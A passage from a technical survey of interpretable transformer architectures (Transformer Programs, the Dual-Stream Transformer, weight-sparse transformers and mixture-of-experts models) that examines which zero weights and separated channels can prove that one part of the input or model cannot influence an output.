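*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) keeps the one-hot gates and separate slots but lets attention heads mix exact matching with a graded score, in proportions that depend on how uncertain the match is. Because the gates still determine which variables a head can read, the backward trace works as before. On a task that counts how many distinct tokens share the same frequency, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%. At the larger size, the new programs sorted with 87.6% accuracy but reversed sequences with only 59.4%.

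*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaces categorical variables with single numbers. Each head copies one number from another position, and each small MLP typically combines two. To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues first drop every variable whose weight in the final sum is below a threshold, then trace backwards from the variables that remain. This deals with the problem of a classifier that reads every variable, but it treats small weights as zero, so the resulting no-influence claims are exact for the extracted program and only approximate for the trained model.

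One could also try to find named variables in an ordinary transformer after training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rewrite a GPT-2-style model as a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The method requires that a fixed linear map can replace each normalization. The program has a separate variable for each path through the residual stream. It begins with two variables, tokens and positions. Every head in the first layer makes a new version of each, and the MLP adds one more, which gives 2 + 2H + 1 variables for H heads. With 12 heads, that is 27 variables after one layer and about 49 trillion after 12 layers, so the exact program is too large to be useful for a model the size of GPT-2 small.

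Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program and accept the result if it makes the same predictions as the original model on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for small models that had learned an algorithm well enough to handle longer inputs than they were trained on, but it failed for models that had not. The pruned connections are not exactly zero in the original model, whose answers may differ from the pruned program's on up to 10% of inputs. The program can suggest which influences matter, but it cannot prove that the others are absent.

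### What accuracy hides

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, re-examined the original design by training 2,160 models on nine algorithmic tasks and scoring whole answers as well as single tokens. On frequency ranking, their best program got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. On adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. The earlier accuracy figures count single tokens, so they greatly overstate the reliability of programs for some tasks.

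A program can be correct on every test example and still make errors on other inputs. One program was trained to output how often each symbol in a sequence occurs, and it was correct on every test sequence. But given seven copies of the symbol 4, it output six. Its code counted seven correctly, but its classifier had no label for seven because no training example had that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

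In one of the study's programs, for frequency ranking, the right answer at one position was 3, but a single variable made the program return 4. Without that variable, the classifier would have scored 3 higher than 4 by 0.1. The variable, which had correctly counted the 4s in the input, subtracted 8.6 from the score for 3 and only 1.4 from the score for 4. A backward trace has to include every variable that the classifier reads, because any of them might change the answer in this way.

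The step that produces exact zeros can also reduce accuracy. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5% of answers completely right while its gates could still mix variables, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%. Later components had adapted to mixtures that the extraction replaced with single variables. Training for longer at lower temperatures helped, but the final score of 56.1% was still well below the peak.

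These programs are also not always easy to understand. Lee and colleagues studied two frequency-ranking programs in detail, each with 96 components and more than 2,000 lines of code. They could explain particular mistakes but could not work out the whole algorithm.

A backward trace is still practical at that size, since a computer only has to follow the variables that each component reads. It takes no longer when inputs have more possible values. Checking that a program's answers are correct is much harder. Lee and colleagues used a solver, which searches for an input that breaks a stated rule. For one program, the solver took about 100 minutes to check all sequences of length 7 and had not finished length 8 after eight hours. They checked length 8 by running the program on all 279,936 sequences instead. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*,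 are developing better automatic checks for a related language, C-RASP, by linking it to a language for which strong checking tools already exist.

Exact checks like these could also find cases of no influence that the path rule misses. For example, a solver could apply the two-copy check for neural networks to a small program, accounting for the matching tables and classifier weights that a backward trace ignores.

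## The Dual-Stream Transformer, which gives each attention head its own channels

Transformer Programs separate variables with one-hot read gates, but gradient descent has trouble finding good gates, and the stream gets wider with every head. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) avoids both problems by fixing the separation before training and keeping the stream's width constant. It splits the residual stream in two according to which kind of component writes to it, and can also divide the stream's coordinates among the attention heads. With independent projections, the content that heads copy cannot flow between heads, but heads can still influence each other through their attention weights, so the paper's claim that information cannot flow between heads is true only of copied content.

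### Two streams

The vector at each position is the sum of a token stream T and a context stream E, which have the same width. T starts as the token's embedding, and only attention heads add to it. E starts at zero, and only MLPs add to it. Layer l computes

T_l = T_(l−1) + Attn_l(N(T_(l−1) + E_(l−1)), N(T_(l−1)))
E_l = E_(l−1) + MLP_l(N(T_l + E_(l−1)))

where N is normalization. Attention has two inputs because the queries and keys come from the sum of the streams, while the values come from T alone.

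In a standard transformer, a head's values can contain what earlier MLPs wrote. Splitting the stream removes this connection because no MLP writes to T, but the MLPs can still affect a head's queries and keys.

Kerce and Fox also tested a frozen version, in which T stays equal to the embeddings and both heads and MLPs write to E.

### Channels for each head

The second restriction divides the D coordinates of each stream into H equal groups, one for each head. In the main experiments, 516 coordinates make six groups of 86. These are the head's channels, and heads with the same number in different layers share them. Four projections can respect the division: the value and output projections of attention, and the two matrices of the MLP. Each can use one of four levels of mixing, with d = D/H:

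| Mixing | Effect of the projection | Parameters | For D = 512, H = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | leaves the input unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | applies a separate matrix to each head's channels | H·d² | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | adds up the heads' channels, weighting each head by a single number | H² | 64 |
| Dense | applies an ordinary matrix to all coordinates | D² | 262,144 |

With two heads, an independent projection has the block-diagonal form

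[W_1, 0; 0, W_2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The zeros are part of the design, so training cannot change them. A Kronecker projection has the form

[a·I, b·I; c·I, d·I],

where a, b, c and d are now single numbers and I is the identity matrix.

A Kronecker projection can't replace an independent one, since it can't swap two coordinates within a head's channels, although Kerce and Fox describe the four levels as a hierarchy in which each can approximate everything the previous ones can. For no-influence claims, it is closer to a dense projection, because every head's channels affect every other head's unless the number for that pair is exactly zero. Its advantage is that people can inspect it, since with six heads each projection has only 36 numbers. Kerce and Fox found that head 0 had become a hub that exchanged information with many others. A developer could set some of these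 numbers to zero and measure the loss in accuracy.

Ordinary normalization would reconnect the heads, so Kerce and Fox normalize each head's channels separately:

N(x)_h = γ_h · (x_h − μ_h)/σ_h + β_h,

where μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of head h's channels alone, and γ_h and β_h are learned.

Suppose that head 1's channels hold (3, 1) and head 2's hold (2, 0). Leaving out the learned terms, ordinary normalization changes head 2's values to about (0.45, −1.34). If head 1's values were (9, 1) instead, head 2's would become about (−0.28, −0.85). Per-head normalization gives (1, −1) for head 2 in both cases. It prevents heads from influencing each other through normalization, whatever the weights, but all four mixing levels use it, so comparing them does not show how much it reduces performance.

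### The cost in accuracy

Kerce and Fox trained small models, with 6 layers and 6 heads, on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. They measured the loss on text that the models had not seen in training, where lower is better:

| Attention projections | MLP projections | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
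| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The percentages make the drop in performance look smaller than it is, because the loss is a logarithm. An increase of 0.20 in the loss lowers the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 18%.

The dense model in this table also has two streams, so the table doesn't show how much splitting the stream raises the loss. In a separate comparison with Kronecker attention, the loss was 2.58 with one stream, 2.67 with two and 2.66 with the token stream frozen. Splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3%, and freezing the token stream didn't raise it further.

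The absolute figures are hard to rely on. The paper gives the model size as 29 million parameters in some places and about 23 million in another. It lists the same four losses once for the normal version and once for the frozen version. A six-headed Kronecker model has a loss of 2.48 in the table above but 2.84 in a test of different head counts, although both used the same vocabulary size and number of passes through the data. That gap is larger than the range of losses in the table, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative.

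*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) reports a larger increase in loss on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The loss was 1.81 for a standard transformer, 1.84 with a frozen token stream, 1.91 with independent attention and 2.10 with independent MLPs, 16% above the standard model. The fully independent model had only 13.4 million parameters, compared with 22.2 million for the standard one, so its smaller size may explain part of the difference.

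To see whether the two streams carry different information, Kerce and Fox trained a model with both and then removed one:

| Change to the trained model | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |
| Token stream replaced with random tokens' embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |

The model depends much more on the token stream. The paper's text states that random embeddings did more harm than zeros, but its figures show the reverse. These results measure how much each stream matters to the predictions, not whether the streams are independent. The update equations show that they aren't, since the MLPs read T and the queries and keys read E.

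### How one head influences another

Kerce and Fox keep the query and key projections dense at every mixing level because queries and keys only produce attention weights, while the restrictions apply where content flows. The restrictions therefore cover explicit flow but not implicit flow.

A model with two heads, A and B, is enough to show the problem. Each head has one channel, and we ignore normalization and the context stream. The stream at each position is then a pair (a, b), where a belongs to head A and b to head B. In the second layer, head B uses b as its query and, as independent mixing requires, as its value. Its key is a, which a dense key projection allows.

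Now suppose that head A in the first layer writes 2 instead of 0 at position 1. At position 2, head B computes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at position 1 | (0, 8) | (2, 8) |
| Stream at position 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Scores for positions 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Head B's output | 4.5 | 7.2 |

Head B's values are 8 and 1 in both cases, and it writes only to its own channel, but its output changes because of what head A wrote. Head B's output is 1 + 7w, where w is its attention weight on position 1, and the number in head A's channel is ln(w/(1 − w)). Anyone who knows the two values can therefore calculate w from head B's output and recover the 2 that head A wrote.

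The same route connects every head to every head in later layers. When the MLPs are also independent, each MLP amounts to six smaller ones, one for each head's channels, so each layer has 12 separate parts. A head in the sixth layer has 60 parts before it. It takes content from only five of them, the heads with the same number in earlier layers, but its queries and keys read all 60.

Sharper attention does not remove this influence. Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores of trained models by up to 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one position. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker attention, 20% with dense attention and 27% with independent attention. The models still produced sensible text, and Kerce and Fox take this as a sign that the models had learned to select particular tokens. But one head can still affect which token another selects, and sharpening makes this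 effect larger when the scores are nearly tied. In the example, raising a from 0 to 0.2 at position 1 moves head B's output from 4.5 to 4.8. With scores multiplied by 16, the same change moves it to 7.7.

### What the channels do guarantee

A weaker claim about copied content still holds if all the attention weights stay fixed and the value and output projections are independent. A head's channels in the token stream then depend only on the same channels of the token embeddings. This is because, in each layer, the values for head B come from B's channels, averaging them over positions adds nothing from other channels, and the output projection writes the result back to B's channels. Per-head normalization also keeps the channels separate.

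Other heads can thus change where head B copies from and in what proportions, but they can't add their own content to what it copies. Head B's output is a weighted average of its values, so in the example it stays between 1 and 8 whatever head A writes. These limits are looser over several layers, because other heads may already have changed the values that head B averages.

The content claim holds even without independent MLPs, because MLPs write only to the context stream and values come only from the token stream. It therefore applies to the model whose loss was 3.3% above the dense model's, not just to the one whose loss was 7.9% above.

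If the MLPs are also independent, the heads' channels stay completely separate at the first position until the output layer. The causal mask lets each head attend only to that position, so its attention weight is always 1 and no other head can change it.

Freezing the token stream guarantees that, at every layer, the value at position j depends only on token j. Changing the third token cannot change what any head would copy from the fifth position, whereas in a standard transformer it can. The third token can still change how much attention the fifth position receives. An attention pattern shows where a head takes its content from, but not which tokens determined the pattern. Kerce and Fox therefore go too far when they conclude that attention patterns in this version directly reveal which tokens influence each position.

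### What full separation would require

Heads would stop influencing each other altogether only if the query and key projections were block-diagonal as well. Each head's attention weights would then depend only on its own channels. With independent values, outputs and MLPs, and per-head normalization, the model would become six transformers running side by side, each 86 coordinates wide. Kerce and Fox's loss figures don't show how much this change would raise the loss, because all their models have dense queries and keys.

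Another option is to keep the dense projections but compute queries and keys only from a frozen token stream. Attention weights would then depend only on the tokens, so no head could change another's weights. But a later head could no longer use an earlier head's output to decide where to attend, as the second head does in the two-head Transformer Program described earlier. With block-diagonal queries and keys, a later head could still do this if it used the same channels as the earlier head.

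The output layer is another obstacle because the model applies ordinary normalization to the final stream and computes each vocabulary token's score from all 516 coordinates. Even if the six parts never interacted earlier, each could influence every score here. Ruling out one head's influence on an output would require a separate final normalization for each head and an output layer that ignores that head's channels.

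To claim that part of the prompt cannot influence an output, a developer would also need to restrict the embeddings, because changing a token changes every coordinate of its embedding and so affects every head's channels. For example, a developer could embed a document only in the channels of heads 4 to 6 and compute an output only from heads 1 to 3. If the channels were fully separate, the document could not influence that output, so this would suit only outputs that should never depend on the document.

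### Measured independence in later models

Related papers mostly test how separate the heads are in practice. In their TinyStories experiments, Kerce and Fox disabled the heads whose attention depended most on word order and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for attending to the right noun over the wrong one, as in "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." The standardized drop was 0.16 for the frozen model with independent attention, 0.30 for the standard transformer and 0.67 for the fully independent model, so the side effects were largest in the model with the most restricted wiring.

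The smallest of these drops is also weak evidence that disabling the heads left the model's ability to choose the right noun intact, because that model had little preference to lose. Its preference fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, while the fully independent model's fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%.

*Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) kept the frozen token stream but trained every layer, not just the last, to predict the next token. Disabling chosen heads had effects 5 to 23 times as large as in a control model without this training. The figure of 23 compares average changes of 1.15 and 0.05 percentage points on 50 test sentences, and the 95% confidence interval for the larger change includes zero. These models use ordinary dense projections and normalization, so they lack the separate channels.

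Kerce (2026) reports in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* that splitting the stream also helps with steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. This measured benefit does not establish a no-influence claim.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) separates streams by position instead. The model inserts an extra token after every input token and makes its predictions there, leaving the original positions to carry information forward. Later positions can attend to an extra token only within a sliding window. The mask therefore rules out direct influence from older extra tokens, but a position close enough to attend to them can still pass their information on.

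## Weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are exactly zero

The Dual-Stream Transformer has zeros that its designers placed before training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero, with the positions of the zeros learned during training. They wanted circuits small enough for people to understand, but each zero also means that one direct connection is missing. We can conclude much less about indirect influence from these zeros, because a few connections per layer can link almost the whole model within a few layers.

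### Holding weights at zero during training

The models follow the design of GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels. After each training step, the training program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two entries of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.02, 0.3 and −1.1, the entries become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.1.

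The same rule applies to the embeddings and biases. The share of weights kept falls from 100% to its target over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next step still computes a gradient for it and may make it large enough to keep. To prevent dead neurons, the program avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights.

The injectivity theorem does not cover this kind of training, because setting small weights to zero is not a gradient step.

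The zeros also make the stream's channels special in a way that a dense transformer's coordinates are not, because rotating the stream would make most of the zeros nonzero. This gives an analyst a reason to draw each channel as a separate wire.

### Nodes, edges and what a zero proves

Gao and colleagues treat the model as a graph. A node is an MLP neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. The smallest MLP circuit is one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, which makes three nodes and two edges.

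Before its activation function, a neuron computes the sum

w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + ... + w_2048·r_2048 + bias,

where r_c is what the MLP reads from channel c. If w_7 is 0, changing r_7 while the other reads stay fixed cannot change the sum. Likewise, if the neuron's write weight for channel 9 is 0, the neuron adds nothing to channel 9. Both are static no-influence claims, which an analyst can prove for every prompt by looking up one number.

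A zero weight between channel 7 and a neuron rules out only direct influence. An earlier layer may have copied the content of channel 7 into channel 8, which the neuron does read. A dense model doesn't support even this limited claim. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online comment by one of the researchers, calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to make sure that interactions are sparse. Weight sparsity also removes the unwanted connections that a narrow shared stream creates.

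### Circuits for simple tasks

To test whether sparse models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 (about 86% probability on the right answer) with all other nodes frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task.

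The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote of either type. A second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so the last position attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The first neuron therefore influences the answer by implicit flow, and the second by explicit flow.

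The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Someone could inspect all 41 by hand. The other 32 matter for a no-influence claim because each is a direct connection that the circuit diagram omits. The explanation also treats the head's query as constant. When Gao and colleagues made it exactly constant, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.000026 per token, so variation in the query does affect the output, though only slightly.

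Other circuits are much less isolated. In one task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The six channels that Gao and colleagues describe in that circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons they left out add 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The bracket circuit also has few edges, yet every earlier token can affect its answer. One head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text and averages a signal that marks open brackets, and the model treats a high average as evidence of a nested list. If the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 tokens give 0.025. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would make the model close a nested list with too few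 brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake.

### Why few edges do not mean few influences

Suppose the residual stream has 2,048 channels, and in each layer every channel affects 10 others, chosen at random, and keeps its own content through the skip connection. A change to one channel then reaches 11 channels after one layer, about 118 after two, about 960 after three and about 2,038 after four. In an 8-layer model, a change anywhere in the first half could therefore spread to almost the whole stream before the output.

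Ten is a reasonable figure only for the sparsest models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with similar dimensions but far fewer zeros, setting between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and a stream of 2,048 channels. If the nonzero weights lie at random, the spread through a single MLP of this size is as follows:

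| Weights at zero | Neurons that read a given channel | Channels each neuron writes to | Channels reached after one MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,048 | 512 | all 2,048 |
| 90% | 819 | 205 | all 2,048 |
| 99% | 82 | 20 | about 1,150 |
| 99.9% | 8 | 2 | about 17 |

How widely a change spreads depends on the square of the share of nonzero weights, because the change passes through two matrices. At 90% zeros, static analysis cannot rule out any influence beyond the direct connections, even within one layer. At 99.9%, it can rule out most influences across one or two layers. For example, assuming 10 connections, a change just before the last two layers does not reach about 94% of the channels.

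The arrangement of the zeros matters more than their number. Take four channels, each of which writes to one other channel per layer, and compare two ways to connect them:

- In a ring, channel 1 writes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. After three layers, every channel has reached every other.
- In pairs, channels 1 and 2 write to each other, and so do 3 and 4. Neither pair can ever influence the other, however many layers there are.

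Both use 4 of the 12 possible connections. Similarly, a large matrix made of two separate blocks keeps two halves of the stream separate at any depth, even though only half its entries are zero. A large random matrix with 99% zeros connects the halves almost immediately. The independent projections of the Dual-Stream Transformer have the block form.

Trained weights are not arranged at random, so a sparse model might contain groups of channels with few connections between them. But Gao and colleagues' method selects weights by size, regardless of position, and a single nonzero weight from one group to another is enough to create a path. A search that follows the nonzero weights could check for such paths quickly, in time proportional to the number of those weights. The paper measures the size of circuits but does not measure how far each node's influence can spread. Anyone could run the search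 on OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which contains the public weights behind the bracket circuit.

Such a search would also have to include one dense part of the models, a table that adds a number to each possible next token's score depending on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Because of it, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens, but it also gives the latest token a direct path to every output score.

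### Normalization and competition between channels

Normalization gives channels another way to influence one another that the list of edges leaves out. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-2's LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. A channel at zero therefore stays at zero, and merging the learned scaling into the weight matrices adds no nonzero entries. But the divisor depends on all 2,048 channels, so normalization couples them as it does in dense models.

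Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the final normalization can make circuits look smaller than they are. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes can then do what many did in the full model. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

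The models also have a selection step that keeps the largest quarter of the values at each set of nodes, again ignoring signs, and sets the rest to zero. This creates an implicit flow, because one channel's value can determine whether another's is kept even when no weight connects them. For example, if a component reads four channels with the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, only the 3 is kept. If the second value rises from 2 to 4, the first channel's output drops from 3 to 0.

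A path search that includes normalization and selection finds a path between almost any two channels within a single layer. The zero weights still support exact claims about what a neuron does with the values it receives. Ruling out influence between channels over several layers would require holding the normalization divisors and the selections fixed, and a change to the prompt can alter both.

Some models rely on selection alone. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a 5-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. They built it as a testbed with known units for checking other interpretability methods. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost fully, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

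About 1 in 1,000 neurons is active in the story model, the same as the proportion of nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. But the story model's weights are dense, and which neurons are inactive depends on the text. Static analysis of its weights can therefore rule out no more influences than in an ordinary transformer.

### How much a circuit leaves out

The pruning method that finds a 12-node circuit freezes the other nodes at their averages, so it doesn't test whether those nodes would influence the task if they varied. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in early experiments it was much harder to pass a stricter test, which replaces each omitted node's value with others that it takes on ordinary text.

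Drori repeated the main experiment with English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. The pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. In one test, the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. About 30 nodes were enough to get this nonsense task right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

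In another test, Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences that mention a man and a woman. Of the 77 circuits that did well on these, many failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, where the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. The omitted nodes therefore influenced the full model's answers. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method rather than sparse weights.

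Comparisons between circuits are also fragile. Sheng and Fu trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model with those in a model where 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical, but many heads had tied scores, and the program listed tied heads in the same order for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

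None of these choices affects which weights are zero, so a claim based on the full list of nonzero weights is more reliable than one based on an extracted circuit, though it will usually rule out less.

Another approach is to explain the nonzero weights one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. One weight, for instance, matters at the words "import" and "from". Rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

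These rules are weaker than no-influence claims. A rule passes only if the places it picks out account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on the loss, and the remaining places for at most a quarter. A weight described as mattering only at "import" may therefore have some effect elsewhere. The tests cover only text like the training data, and the rules predict when a weight matters but not what it computes.

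### Cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for this can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights do not fill solid blocks, so the processor either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training adds more computation because it still calculates gradients for the weights at zero.

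Zeros in large blocks should avoid some of this overhead, since a processor can skip a whole block. The arrangement that separates channels would then also need less compute to run, although it would restrict which connections could form during training.

The other limit is size. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open challenge a year later.

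A comparison in Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, provides similar evidence. They trained a sparse model with 26.8 million nonzero weights and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of the tasks, disabling the circuit had almost no effect or improved the result. The model was only about 68% sparse and had no selection step, so the comparison is not a direct test of Gao and colleagues' sparsest design.

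### Whether a claim carries over to a dense model

Because sparse models require so much compute, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way forward. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of maps before each attention and MLP block. One map converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other converts it back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also passes the output of one model's earlier layers through a map into the other model's later layers, and rewards final outputs that match the dense model's.

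In one test, the researchers gave both models code with a double-quoted string. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests show that a sparse channel can correspond to something the dense model uses. They don't show that connections missing from the sparse model are also missing from the dense one.

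An exact claim about a prompt does not carry over, because the injectivity theorem applies to the dense model whatever the sparse one does. An approximate claim could. Let f be an output of the dense model and g the same output of the sparse model, and suppose that b has no influence on g. If f and g never differ by more than ε, then for any b and b′

|f(a, b) − f(a, b′)| ≤ |f(a, b) − g(a)| + |g(a) − f(a, b′)| ≤ 2ε.

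For example, if the two models' probabilities always agreed to within 1 percentage point, b could change the dense model's probability by at most 2 points. This agreement has to hold for every prompt the claim covers. Bridge training only reduces the average difference on training text, so it does not provide such an ε.

Yan and colleagues instead start from the dense weights and replace a matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. They treat each coordinate between A and B as a unit with few connections. This worked for one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters and for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. But the product can remove a connection between an input coordinate and an output coordinate only by differing from W. For one GPT-2 matrix, when A and B together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the error was about 37% of W's size, even when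 the researchers fitted the weights directly.

Additional training can make up for some of this error, but it changes the model further. After replacing all 48 matrices, Yan and colleagues trained the nonzero entries on 16.4 million tokens of text, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used further training to make the attention of already trained models sparse. In GPT-2, the remaining attention connections overlapped with the dense model's strongest ones more than chance would predict, but the overlap was limited. The paper concludes that the new circuits are not simply pruned versions of the old ones. The dense model may therefore use connections that are missing from the sparse version.

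## Mixture-of-experts models, which route inputs to separate modules

The zeros in a weight-sparse transformer are the same for every prompt. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model also leaves most of its weights out of each computation, but it selects which ones while it runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Because the prompt determines which weights go unused, they support almost no static claim about the prompt. If the selection depends on a user's access rights instead, an exact claim is possible, but it concerns the model's training data rather than its input.

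### How the layer works

An MoE layer replaces a transformer layer's single MLP with several MLPs, called experts, and a router. At each position, the router multiplies the vector x from the residual stream by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) writes the standard layer as

y = E_shared(x) + g_1·E_1(x) + ... + g_N·E_N(x).

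Here g_i is expert i's softmax weight if its score is among the K highest, and exactly 0 otherwise. E_shared, which some models leave out, is an expert that processes every token. The layer adds y to the residual stream, as an ordinary MLP would. All tokens share the same attention heads, embeddings and output layer.

Skipped experts have gate values of exactly zero, so if an expert is skipped at some position in a given prompt, changing its weights does not change what the layer writes at that position. A static claim has to cover every prompt, and another prompt may use that expert.

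### Why skipped experts rule out so little

An analyst who wants to make a claim about every prompt has to include all the experts in the diagram. Each expert reads from and writes to the whole residual stream, so the layer has at least as many paths as an ordinary MLP.

With 8 experts and 4,096 stream coordinates, almost every router matrix without bias terms can produce any ranking of the experts, given a suitable stream vector. To prove that certain experts never run, an analyst would therefore have to show that no prompt produces a vector that selects them. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule out experts that never run, because top-K selection is not a smooth function. If 4 of the 8 experts run at each position, there are 70 possible selections per layer and about 10^59 combinations across 32 layers.

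An expert can also influence a position where it was skipped. If expert 5 runs at position 3, it writes its output to the residual stream there, and a later attention head can carry the result to position 10, where expert 5 never ran. Later routers also receive this result as part of their input.

The router itself is another route for influence. Suppose the stream at some position has two coordinates, u and v, and the layer runs one of two experts. Expert 1 returns 10u and expert 2 returns u, so neither reads v. The router gives expert 1 the score v and expert 2 the score −v. With u = 2, the layer computes:

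| | v = 0.1 | v = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.1 and −0.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Expert that runs | 1 | 2 |
| Its result | 20 | 2 |
| Its softmax weight | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Layer's output | 11.0 | 1.1 |

The output falls by a factor of ten because of a coordinate that no expert reads. This is an implicit flow, like the influence of attention scores. It can occur without a change of expert. Raising v from 0.1 to 0.2 keeps expert 1 running but increases its weight to 0.60, so the output rises to 12.0. An analyst who recorded only which expert ran and what it read would miss both effects.

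The choice of route also affects predictions in real models. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) held four MoE models fixed and compared each token's usual route with others that need the same amount of computation. On uncertain tokens in difficult reasoning problems, some alternative routes consistently gave the right next token a higher probability. Retraining only the last layer's router changed the scores of two of the models on competition mathematics.

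Proof that an expert didn't run would also be weak evidence about what knowledge the model used. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that contribute most to different kinds of text, such as code, medicine and mathematics. These neurons were spread over experts that also handled other subjects. Experts with unusually many neurons specific to one kind of text received a larger share of the routing for that text than for other kinds, but only by 4 to 26 percentage points.

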